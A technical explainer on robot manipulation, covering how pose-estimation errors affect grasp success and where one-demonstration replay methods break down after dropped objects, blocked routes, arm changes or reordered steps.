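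An estimate of an object's pose can pass a standard accuracy test and still have errors that make a grasp fail. One common test accepts an estimate if it places points on the object, on average, within a tenth of the object's diameter of their true positions. In the simulations in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026), grasps planned from estimates that passed this test succeeded in 79.1% of scenes, compared with 85.6% for grasps planned from the true pose.

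A policy that keeps observing objects as it acts can tolerate larger pose errors. *OA-WAM* (2026) reports that a policy using object poses succeeded in 97.8% of long tasks with pose noise of 1 cm and 5°, and in 88.7% with 5 cm and 20°. The tasks differ from those of Vitiello and colleagues, where an error of about 2 cm halved success, so the comparison is only suggestive. Feedback does not help if the perception error persists. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) attributes many failures in real pushing experiments to wrong pose estimates, which led to wrong predictions of where to push.

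### States that stay far

Relative coordinates can help after the gripper drops a cup if the cup lands upright. The gripper is then above or beside the cup, as it was before the grasp, so a policy that matches states at every step can repeat the approach. This can fail if the cup lands on its side. For example, if the gripper originally approached from the left and the cup toppled to the left, rotating the demonstrated approach with the cup would bring the gripper up through the table. The robot then needs a new grasp, which the demonstration does not contain.

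A blocked route makes a state unlike any demonstration, because a useful description must include the obstacle, and no demonstrated state contains it. If the description omits the obstacle, the state may appear to match a demonstration perfectly even as the robot runs into the obstacle. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect MT3's replay to cause such collisions, but they did not test scenes with objects in the way.

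In two RoboTwin tasks, the robot had to use its left arm in some scenes and its right arm in others. Shifting or rotating a left-arm demonstration cannot produce a right-arm one, so Qian and colleagues supplied one demonstration per arm and trained a separate editor for each.

Changing the order of the steps causes a similar problem. OneDemo always runs its segments in the demonstrated order. It can make an unnecessary segment very short, but it cannot swap segments or return to an earlier one. If the robot drops the cup on the way to the shelf, OneDemo goes on to the placing segment with an empty gripper.
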